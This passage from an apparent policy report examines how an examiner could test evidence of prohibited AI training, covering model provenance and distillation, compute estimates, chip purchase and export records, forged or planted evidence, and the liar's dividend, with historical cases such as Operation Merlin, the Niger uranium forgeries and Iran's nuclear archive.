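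Other details should have made a reader cautious. Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers, so they divide text into tokens differently, and the researchers could only guess how Huawei might have replaced Qwen's. The paper says in one place that Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens and in another 15 trillion. Three of its references have serial numbers ending in 01234, 01235 and 01236, which look like placeholders. These problems don't affect the correlations, but they are a reason to recalculate them from the public weights, as anyone can, before relying on them.

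The accuser's identity was also unclear. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese outlet TMTPost, described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. HonestAGI later deleted the paper from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

Huawei replied within a day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code. That could explain why a copyright notice from the Qwen team remained in Huawei's published code. Developers often reuse code lawfully and keep such notices because the license requires it, so the notice is weak evidence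 about the weights. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) noted that a former employee also claimed Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

The exchange established that Huawei had reused some code, but not where the weights came from. Huawei issued its denial without training records that outsiders could check, and HonestAGI's test could not distinguish copying from the use of similar methods. Zhu and colleagues' second test would be more informative because it checks for shared starting weights and allows for different architectures. An Examiner who receives a correlation like 0.927 should ask for the scores of many pairs of unrelated models, including models of similar size from developers who use similar methods.

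### Distillation and resemblance

A developer can also make one model resemble another without using the other's weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's abilities, phrasing and mistakes, and may even give the teacher's name as its own. Zhu and colleagues' test classifies the two models as independent because they have different starting weights.

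In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed the campaigns to them mainly through internet addresses and other account data. A resemblance between the models would have been much weaker evidence. Answers from popular chatbots are common on the web, so a developer who collects ordinary web pages will train on some of those answers without opening an account.

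Similar outputs are also an unreliable sign of shared descent. Zhu and colleagues compared how several models predicted the next token and found that Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from its parent than two unrelated models did. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a more careful comparison, which runs each model on 250 inputs and checks the similarities against documented relationships. Its results can suggest hypotheses about descent for further testing, but they do not establish that a particular student model learned from a particular teacher.

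A developer anywhere could make a model write like one from the accused state's best-known laboratory by training it on that model's answers, with or without permission. A resemblance between the leaked model and the laboratory's model therefore does not establish theft, and it is no evidence of which building the leaked model was trained in.

### Estimating the training compute

The Examiner can estimate the FLOP behind a model from the same relationship that gives the duration of a training step:

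total FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Investigators can count a model's weights exactly, but they have to infer the number of training tokens, which causes most of the error in estimating training compute. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both have a version with 70 billion weights. Meta trained the Llama 2 version on 2 trillion tokens, which puts it just below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the Llama 3.1 version on about 15 trillion, which puts it well above the limit.

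Suppose the leaked model also has 70 billion weights and uses all of them for each token. The Examiner tests its ability on questions that are unlikely to have been in its training data, and finds that it falls between the two Llamas. A reasonable guess might be 5 trillion tokens, with an error of a factor of three either way:

| Model | Training tokens | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
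| Leaked model, low estimate | 1.7 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
| Leaked model, best estimate | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Leaked model, high estimate | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The best estimate is twice the limit, but the range extends below it, so this model can't establish a violation. The estimate is much more useful against the invented file, which alleges 10^26 FLOP. To use that much compute on 70 billion weights, the trainer would have needed about 240 trillion tokens, 16 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Even at the high estimate, the 16,000 chips in the file could have finished the training in 11.5 days. An accuser who says they took 60 days to produce this model has to account for the other seven weeks.

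Several things can widen the range further. Better data, better methods and distillation let a newer model reach the same ability with fewer FLOP, so comparing it with older models tends to overestimate the computation used to train it. The estimate may be too low if the developer trained a larger model and then cut it down, as Meta did to make some of its small Llama models. It also misses much of the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, because the number of training tokens does not reflect the computation needed to generate those answers.

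The compute estimate also depends on the model's ancestry. Pangu has 72 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. If Huawei trained it from scratch on 13 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the MIRI draft would allow. If Huawei had started from Qwen, it could have reached the same ability with far fewer tokens of its own, and the 13 trillion figure would be in doubt. The Examiner should therefore finish the tests of descent before attributing any FLOP to the accused state.

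### Dating a model by what it knows

A model can't learn about an event that happens after its training ends. If the alleged run ended in early May 2026 but the leaked model can describe that September's US–China summit in detail, someone must have trained it, or trained it further, after the summit.

The Examiner can write 100 multiple-choice questions about each month's events, with four answers to each, and run the model without internet access or any instructions that might contain news. Guessing would give about 25 correct answers and seldom more than 34. If the model gets around 70 right for every month up to January and around 25 from March onward, its training data probably ended in between. The questions should avoid scheduled events such as elections, whose results a model might predict. The Examiner should also test models whose training data ended on known dates, to see how scores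 decline as those dates approach. People keep writing about an event for months, so a model's training data contains little about the last few weeks it covers.

The test gives an earliest date for the finished weights but no latest date. A developer can train a model in December on data collected in January, so a model that can't describe recent events isn't necessarily old. Some developers also update a model with a small amount of further training, and an honest accuser may have obtained an updated copy, so late information in the model doesn't prove fabrication. An accuser with an updated copy should be able to say when the source copied the file, and that date must be later than any event the model can describe.

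### Tokenizers, software and memorized text

The weights usually come with a tokenizer, which contains a fixed list of text fragments. The model has a row of weights for each fragment. If the list exactly matches a public tokenizer's, the trainer probably borrowed it, which is common and lawful. Some rows may have barely changed from their starting values because their fragments almost never appeared in the training data. If many fragments from one language have such rows, the trainer probably used little text in that language. An accuser who says the model was built for speakers of that language should explain why it was trained on so little of it.

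The settings file often names the version of the software that saved the weights. The Examiner can check when that version was released, but as with a resaved log, a newer version may only mean that somebody converted the file.

Models also memorize some of their training text, especially passages that appear many times. If the leaked model can complete internal documents from the accused laboratory word for word, the trainer must have had those documents or text that quoted them. This is better evidence than output that names the laboratory as the model's developer, but it isn't proof, because a rival could have stolen the documents and trained on them. The Examiner should find out who else had copies, and whether the model can reproduce a wide range of the laboratory's documents or only a few incriminating ones.

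### What the real trainer would still have

The finished weights are a small part of what a training run produces. The 70-billion-weight model takes 140 gigabytes, while a full checkpoint, which also includes the optimizer state (running averages used in training), takes about 840. The trainer would also have earlier checkpoints and a record of which data the model saw in what order. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes that a developer hand over its checkpoints and this record to prove which data it used, but warns that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant.

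The Examiner should ask the accuser for these materials, but it is not suspicious if the accuser lacks them, because a spy may have had time to copy only the finished weights. If the accuser does have them, they could be genuine stolen records, or the accuser may have trained the model itself. A hundred full checkpoints would take up 84 terabytes, and the accuser should explain how anyone moved that much data out of a guarded building unnoticed.

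*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) examines how a trainer could prove which data produced a set of weights. In one method, the trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. This makes it harder to invent a false training history for finished weights. The other method uses the fact that a model performs unusually well for a while on data it has just seen. If a training record lists certain documents immediately before a checkpoint, the model saved at that checkpoint should perform unusually well on them. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known on proof-of-learning, the method of verifying a training run by repeating parts of it, but they may not catch newer ones.

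The order of the training data can also link a model to its trainer. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) develops a test for a developer who suspects that somebody has reused its model. Models tend to memorize text better when it appears late in training. The developer checks whether the suspect model predicts documents from later in the developer's training order better than earlier ones, and compares this trend with the trends for random orders. An unrelated model should not show a trend specific to the developer's order, even if it was trained on the same documents. To limit what it reveals, the developer could disclose only part of the order, such as the sequence of Wikipedia articles. Some versions of the test need large amounts of text from the suspect model, and others require training several more models for comparison.

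If a company in a third country recognizes the leaked model as its own, it could clear an innocent state by producing a record of the order in which the training data was used and showing that the model follows it. But anyone holding the weights could rank documents by how well the model remembers them and present the ranking as a training record. The Examiner should therefore give the result full weight only if the company lodged a hash of the order during training or can show in another way that the order is older than the leak.

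### Operation Merlin

Even finding the model on the accused state's own servers would not prove that the state trained it, because a foreign intelligence service could have planted it there. In Operation Merlin, the CIA gave Iranian officials nuclear designs that its own experts had prepared to look foreign.

The cables that the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) released at the trial of former CIA officer Jeffrey Sterling describe how the agency made the designs. A US national laboratory copied a Russian firing set, the device that triggers a nuclear weapon's detonators, and hid faults in the plans to waste Iran's time and money. A second Russian scientist helped with the design and was to put its terms into authentic Russian.

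The CIA then gave the plans to another group of experts at the laboratory without telling them what the plans were. The group, which had more than 200 years of combined experience, worked on the design for three months, fixed some of the faults and got a version working on a bench. According to the cable, the experts regarded it as a legitimate Russian system and never suspected sabotage. This is strong evidence that even excellent specialists can miss a fabrication if they examine only its contents.

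In early 2000, Merlin left the plans, wrapped in newspaper, in a mailbox at Iran's mission to the IAEA in Vienna, but Iran never replied. The blueprint had cost at least $1.5 million to develop, according to emptywheel's *What Was the CIA Really Doing with Merlin by 2003?* (2015). Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2015) that the CIA had also used the program against other countries.

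Nothing in the cables suggests that the CIA wanted inspectors to find the plans, but if they had, they would have found a convincing American weapon design, produced by a laboratory in the United States, in an Iranian office. After the trial, two diplomats told Bloomberg that the IAEA would probably review the intelligence it had received about Iran. Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the agency, said the story showed that hostile services could "plant a 'smoking gun' in Iran for the IAEA to find", a remark reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S., Iran Explore Option of 10-Year Nuclear Freeze* (2015). *IAEA May Review Intelligence on Iran Case*, the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune's version of the Bloomberg report, adds that the agency had never acknowledged receiving tampered evidence. An IAEA spokesman said the agency assessed all its information thoroughly, and one of the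 diplomats said it also used satellite images and public sources.

The IAEA's final assessment that December shows two ways of handling such documents. One was to look for the places they described. Some of the intelligence named three workshops that had allegedly made parts for a missile warhead. Inspectors watched videos of all three, visited the two that were still operating, and confirmed that they matched the descriptions. This showed that whoever wrote the documents knew about real workshops, but a well-informed forger could have known that much.

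The agency also distinguished between having a document and using it. In 2005 it identified a 15-page paper in Iran about making uranium metal parts. Ten years later it reported finding no sign of any Iranian activity that could be traced directly to that paper, or to weapon designs from the smuggling network suspected of supplying them.

An Examiner who finds the leaked model on a server in the accused state should look for signs that the training happened there. A local run would have written many checkpoints to storage over several weeks, each a little different from the last. A planted model might appear all at once as a finished 140-gigabyte file, but so might a model that an engineer had lawfully downloaded. If the site has Cankaya's devices on its network cables, the operator can check its stored traffic against the shared hashes and show whether the model came in from outside.

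## Testing purchase and shipping records for AI chips

Most purchase records come from outside the accused state's data centers, unlike logs, telemetry and weights. Someone has to buy 16,000 H100s before a model can be trained on them, and the sale leaves records with companies and government offices in several countries.

### The papers behind a genuine purchase

The chips in the invented file would normally travel as 2,000 eight-chip servers. Nvidia designs the chips, pays a factory to make them, and sells them on circuit boards to server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. The builder adds ordinary processors, memory and network cards, tests each server, and sells it to a data center or a distributor. A freight company then takes the servers through two customs services, and banks transfer the buyer's payment to the seller.

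| Party | Records it keeps | Details that a forged copy would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Sales ledger, serial numbers, warranty claims | Which builder received each chip, and when |
| Server builder | Parts list and test results for each server | Which chips went into which server |
| Distributor | Order, invoice, buyer's statement of intended use | Invoice number, price, buyer |
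| Freight company and insurer | Waybill, packing list, policy | Weight, number of crates, flight, insured value |
| Customs in both countries | Export and import declarations | Product code, weight, value, recipient |
| Banks | Payment messages | Amount, date, account holders |
| Data center | Delivery receipts, equipment register | Serial number and rack position |

The Examiner can start by checking weight and price. One of Nvidia's own H100 servers weighs about 170 kilograms packed, so 2,000 of them would weigh 340 tonnes and fill three or four large cargo aircraft. At $250,000 to $300,000 each, they would cost $500 million to $600 million. A waybill for 40 tonnes would cover only about 235 of these servers, so the accuser would need to produce the other waybills or explain how the rest arrived.

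### When nobody is left to ask

The quickest way to test an invoice is to ask the seller named on it whether the sale took place, using contact details from an official register rather than the invoice. A real distributor can look up the invoice number and may find that it belongs to another customer or doesn't exist. But a seller that broke export law has a reason to deny a genuine sale, so the Examiner should also ask to see the neighboring entries in the ledger and check the sale with the server builder.

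An invoice from a shell company, a firm that exists mainly on paper, is much harder to disprove. If the company has dissolved, it has no staff to question, and its books may not have survived. Real smugglers also use shell companies, so an invoice that can't be checked could easily appear in a true or a false accusation and deserves almost no weight by itself.

The Examiner can still investigate the shell company's supplier and the company that received the servers. A shell company doesn't make chips, so it must have bought them from somebody, and 2,000 servers must have gone to a building with enough power to run them. If the accuser can document only the shell company's part of the sale, there is no evidence that any chips moved.

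Company registers can expose wrong dates and names. A firm incorporated in June could not have signed a contract in March of the same year, and a director who resigned in 2024 should not be signing orders in 2026. But registration doesn't prove that a company traded, since a forger can register a company too. The file that a bank compiled when it opened the company's account is better evidence, because banks generally have to identify an account's owners.

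### Checking the shipment

Nvidia can check the serial numbers against its sales records. If Nvidia never issued them, the document is false. A match proves only that the chips exist, because a forger could have copied the numbers from labels or from photographs of second-hand equipment. The Examiner should ask what has happened to each chip since the sale. If a customer in another country returned one for repair during the alleged run, somebody probably copied its number.

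Delivery dates have to be consistent with both the product's release and the alleged training run. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 and began shipping it the following year, so a receipt for a cluster of H200s delivered in June 2023 is false. An order can predate the release, because large customers buy in advance. A run could not have used 16,000 chips from its first day if half the servers holding them arrived three weeks later.

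Next, the Examiner compares the export declaration with the import declaration. The first six digits of the product codes should usually match, because most countries use the same ones, and the weights should nearly agree. The values often differ for innocent reasons, such as one country including freight and insurance. A missing import declaration isn't evidence of forgery, because a smuggler would avoid filing an honest one. Either government may be a party to the dispute, so records from a country the goods passed through can be especially useful.

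The airline can confirm that the flight took place and how much cargo it carried. An insurer should have a record of a policy for half a billion dollars' worth of servers. Payments are harder to invent, because a dollar transfer between two Asian companies usually passes through at least one American bank, and each bank involved keeps a message with the same reference number. Bank secrecy may prevent the Examiner from seeing these messages, so an agreement would need to provide for access in advance.

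If the accused state allows an inspection, the inspectors should choose servers at random and read the serial numbers electronically as well as from the labels. Better still, they should send each chip a challenge that it can answer correctly only with its secret identity key, since moving a label to another chip would not let that chip pass.

Finding restricted chips in China does not prove they were imported illegally either. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for selling chips in the H200's class there. The buyer must screen for unauthorized remote users, and each shipment must be tested in the United States before export. A lawful shipment should therefore have a test record, which an innocent buyer can produce.

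### The forged papers on Niger's uranium

The best-known forged purchase records in arms control described an agreement by Niger to supply Iraq with uranium, which would have been evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear weapons program. A foreign government had given the papers to the United States, according to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The papers suggested that by early 2001 Niger had planned to send several tons of "pure uranium".

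The IAEA asked for the papers in autumn 2002, soon after the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons. The New Yorker (2003) reported that the agency got them only after months of pleading. The United States gave them to Jacques Baute, who led the agency's work on Iraq, in February 2003. His team found within hours that they were fakes. A reporter recalled in BusinessLIVE (2023) that Baute needed only "a few Google searches".

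The errors concerned names, dates and offices. Sources told CNN (2003) that the signature of Niger's president, Tandja Mamadou, on one letter looked "childlike" and was clearly not his. Another letter was dated October 2000, but it was on paper from the military government of the 1980s and its supposed signatory had not been foreign minister since 1989. Baute's team needed no knowledge of uranium to check a minister's term of office, and an Examiner can check a company director's term without being an expert on chips.

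The IAEA took months to obtain the papers but only hours to test them. It gave the United States its analysis on March 3. Four days later its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded" (Dawn, *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*). The CIA accepted the finding on March 11, and the invasion of Iraq began nine days later.

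American officials had doubted the claim well before then. The CIA had sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger in early 2002, and he came back thinking a sale was very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in writing from an assessment that other agencies had approved, calling the claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa "highly dubious" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004). President Bush still told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

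Many of the people using the claim had not examined the papers closely. According to a US chronology released by the Justice Department, the CIA did not receive translations from the State Department until February 7, 2003. The translations left out the errors of format and grammar that would have been important clues. According to the same chronology, American officials briefing the IAEA a few days earlier cited "two streams of reporting" on the uranium but admitted that the United States could not confirm them. An Examiner would need to know whether both streams came from the same papers.

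The CIA's paper adds that the United States expressed concern about the documents' veracity when it handed them over. Officials apparently relied on that warning instead of running a test that would have taken an afternoon. A senior IAEA official told The New Yorker that he "would have expected more checking" of evidence that had reached such a high level.

The same official could not imagine that a serious intelligence agency had made such bad documents. The case is strong evidence that governments can overlook obvious errors. But because these documents were so crude, we can infer little from them about how quickly an Examiner would expose a competent forgery.

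### DeepSeek and the Blackwell chips

The real accusations closest to a charge of prohibited training are those against the Chinese company DeepSeek. The United States bans sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand Blackwell chips.

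The alleged route began in countries where Nvidia could lawfully sell the chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), dealers installed the servers in data centers there, waited until server companies had inspected them, then took them apart and shipped the pieces to China. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* adds that the dealers allegedly deceived customs and preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move. If this is true, the chip maker's and server builder's records would correctly show a delivery to a lawful buyer, and only later records or an inspection could reveal the diversion. Bloomberg's summary did not name the countries, so an outsider would not know whose customs records to request.

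Nvidia replied that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" and called such a scheme "farfetched", according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. In February 2026 a senior US official repeated the accusation to Reuters and said the chips were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips from its model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). This prediction may have been an honest warning, but an accuser could use it to explain away any failure to find evidence.

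Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (DePue, 2026) provided some evidence in November. It analyzed weights that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had published themselves, so no accuser could have planted the evidence. A chip's processor cores generate a model's random starting weights in parallel, so the number of cores affects where each random value goes. A faint trace of those values survives training. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of settings for the ones that reproduced this trace.

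Two DeepSeek models released in April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 usable cores depending on the version, while DeepSeek-V3 matched the older generation. DePue measured how far each match stood above random variation, in sigmas. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma in a search that large. The best matches for the six Chinese models that appeared to use Blackwell ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

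This is strong evidence that DeepSeek, or somebody working for it, used Blackwell chips to create the starting weights. It suggests, but does not prove, that the same chips were used for the training. DePue also says the analysis doesn't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke export law. The official's claim about Inner Mongolia therefore still lacks published support.

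Nvidia's position has since changed. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he still said Nvidia had followed the rules. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, his defense is that the company did not know, and a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company. Huang was speaking about smuggling in general, so his admission doesn't confirm the claims about DeepSeek.

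The hearing also raised doubts about whether Nvidia is a neutral witness. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of Megaspeed's former executives. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026) still describes the diversion only as suspected.

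The Commerce Department had begun that investigation. It moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators about it and said one of their superiors had given permission, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). An Examiner should still ask Nvidia about serial numbers, but should separately ask the server builder and the distributor the same question.

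### What proved smuggling looks like

Court cases give a better idea of the evidence that genuine smuggling leaves. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments back to China. In a related case, they alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company called "Sandkyan", and that the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

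False papers are therefore normal in a genuine smuggling case. If an Examiner finds a false declaration in a file, the accuser may have forged it, or a smuggler may have written it to deceive customs. A smuggler usually has reason to conceal the chip model and the Chinese buyer, while a forger trying to frame China needs the file to reveal them. A customs form that lists 2,000 banned servers for a secret Chinese laboratory should make the Examiner suspect forgery. A real smuggler might record the same details in a private spreadsheet or message, because smugglers have to keep track of their goods.

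Labels can also mislead inspectors. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro with diverting servers to China. The indictment alleged that they set up thousands of nonworking dummy servers to deceive auditors and moved labels from the real machines onto the dummies. Even as allegations, these are a good reason for inspectors to switch on a sample of servers and compare each chip's electronic identity with its label.

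Neither prosecution required anyone to show what the chips computed. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s, which could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three days. The same chips could also be used for years to answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats finding hidden chips and accounting for the work of known ones as separate tasks. An accuser who proves illegal import has shown that the buyer could have trained a large model and was willing to break American law, but still needs logs, power records or weights to show that a training run took place.

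A developer can also break a training limit with chips it bought lawfully. DePue estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models from April, took two to three months on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. At 16-bit speed and the 35 percent utilization that DePue assumes, that is roughly 10^25 FLOP, or ten times the MIRI draft's limit. If the draft had been in force, the run would have violated it even if DeepSeek had bought every chip lawfully.

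### Chips rented abroad

A company can train on chips it never imported by renting a cluster in another country and sending its code and data over the internet. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The chips DePue detected could have been in a similar data center. If so, a purchase record would name the data center's owner and might not name the company that did the training.

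A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, should make the renter easier to identify. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate who their customers are and who owns them. Data centers that were already serving such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

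The rule also requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. For a cluster in Johor, an Examiner may now find a license application, an ownership check and an exporter's report as well as the invoice and waybill.

These records won't cover every cluster large enough to break an agreement. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation:

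989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 760 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore rent a cluster just below the threshold and break the MIRI draft's limit without triggering the rule's license requirement. Splitting a larger cluster between sites would not avoid the requirement, because the rule adds together data centers linked to work as one.

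The Examiner can also check licenses against the rule's date. A license purportedly issued under the rule but dated August 2026 would be false, because it predates the rule. A missing license from that month proves much less, because lawyers disagree about what the law required then. In May the bureau had published guidance that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a license wherever the chips were, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement dated from 2023. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's statements about earlier remote access "contestable".

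The US government will hold the license files and may also be the accuser, so the Examiner should compare the files with the data center's own copies and rental contracts. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips, which may eventually give it a third set of records. Even complete records would show only who could use the chips and when.

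## When the accused state says genuine evidence is fake

Because forgery is plausible, a guilty state can claim that a rival fabricated a genuine log or invoice. It may not need to convince the Examiner if other governments become too unsure to act.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2018), in *Deep Fakes*, called this advantage the liar's dividend. They warned that realistic fake audio and video would help liars escape blame for things they had done, because people would know that such fakes exist.

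*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. Suppose observers believe that 900 of every 1,000 recordings are genuine and 100 are fake, but can't tell which. If someone denies a genuine recording, observers will think there is a 10 percent chance that the denial is true. Now suppose that 800 of the genuine recordings carry digital signatures. That leaves 100 genuine and 100 fake recordings unsigned, so a denial of any of them has a 50 percent chance of being true. A denial of a signed recording has almost no chance of being true, unless somebody has stolen the key. Under a training agreement, sensors that sign their readings would make those readings very hard to deny, but they would also make a whistleblower's unsigned photograph easier to dismiss.

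In *The Liar's Dividend* (American Political Science Review, 2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured the effect on voters. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real former politician making an offensive remark. Some then read a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the report false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no reply. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

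The table gives the change in support in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| How participants learned of the remark | Reply stressing uncertainty | Reply blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
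| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read the text and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Denials sometimes helped the politician without clearly changing what people believed. When the researchers asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, the share who thought so fell from 44 percent to about 35, but earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change. Alleging misinformation did only slightly better than a plain denial, and the difference could be due to chance. Fakes may therefore give liars less of an added advantage than the term suggests.

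These results are a poor guide to how an Examiner would react. The participants spent a few minutes on a story they could not check, whereas an Examiner has weeks, original files and other people's copies. The results apply better to the legislators and voters who decide whether a finding leads to sanctions, although accusing a foreign government of breaking a treaty differs greatly from accusing a local politician of an insult. Prior loyalties may matter even more in international disputes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, and found that only 10.3 percent mentioned AI. Most people judged the recording by its source and their own politics.

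The difference between text and video should worry an accuser, because most of a file about AI training is text and numbers. Video may also have become easier to dismiss as fake since 2022, because anyone can now make a realistic fake. Some evidence suggests that a prompt correction helps. In one experiment, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain, but that gain was only 0.08.

### The Iranian nuclear archive

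On January 31, 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and 183 CDs on Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented some of the material on television that April. Iran said the documents were fake, and Abbas Araghchi, then a deputy foreign minister, called the presentation childish and ridiculous.

The New York Times reported in July 2018 that American and British officials had compared the archive's papers with others they had received earlier from spies and defectors, and believed the archive was genuine. The comparison is useful evidence only if the earlier papers had a separate origin, and Iran had long called those forgeries too.

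The IAEA was in a better position because it could collect evidence itself. It doesn't publish which document led it to which place, but after the theft it began asking Iran about Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. It also visited Turquzabad, a warehouse district that Netanyahu had named at the United Nations in September 2018.

| Place | Suspected activity | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
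| Turquzabad | Storing nuclear material or equipment until 2018 | Particles of processed uranium in samples from 2019 |
| Varamin | Processing uranium, before Iran demolished the site in 2004 | Particles of processed uranium in samples from 2020 |
| Marivan | Testing explosives in 2003 | Particles of processed uranium in samples from 2020 |
| Lavisan-Shian | Working with uranium metal in 2003 | Nothing, because Iran had razed the site and a visit seemed pointless |

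In January 2020, the agency asked to visit Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for seven months, saying the questions were based on fabricated intelligence. Meanwhile, satellite images showed work at Marivan that looked like an attempt to clean up part of the site. Iran agreed to the visits in August, after the agency's board passed a resolution calling for access.

The particles are much stronger evidence than any agreement between documents, because IAEA inspectors took the samples without Israel's involvement. They support the archive's account of those sites, though they can't authenticate every page. Iran then changed its denial, suggesting that saboteurs might have contaminated the sites, which no test of the documents could have ruled out. The IAEA found Iran's explanations for Varamin and Turquzabad not technically credible, and concluded in May 2025 that Iran had run an undeclared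 nuclear program until the early 2000s.

The evidence from Marivan was less clear. Iran said that another country had once operated a mine and a laboratory there, and in 2023 the IAEA accepted this as a possible source of the particles, though it still believed that Iran had tested explosives at the site. An Examiner who had treated the particles as conclusive would have had to withdraw that conclusion.

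Iran still rejects the archive, and outsiders have seen only what Israel chose to show them. Most of the papers also date from before 2004, so even if they are all genuine, they are poor evidence of what Iran was doing in 2018.

The IAEA could still detect uranium at Varamin 16 years after the demolition, but an Examiner who visited a data center years after a training run would probably find nothing. An operator can wipe the checkpoints in hours, and chips look the same whether they were used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. The Examiner would therefore have to depend on records that somebody else had kept since the run.

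### The graves at Minab

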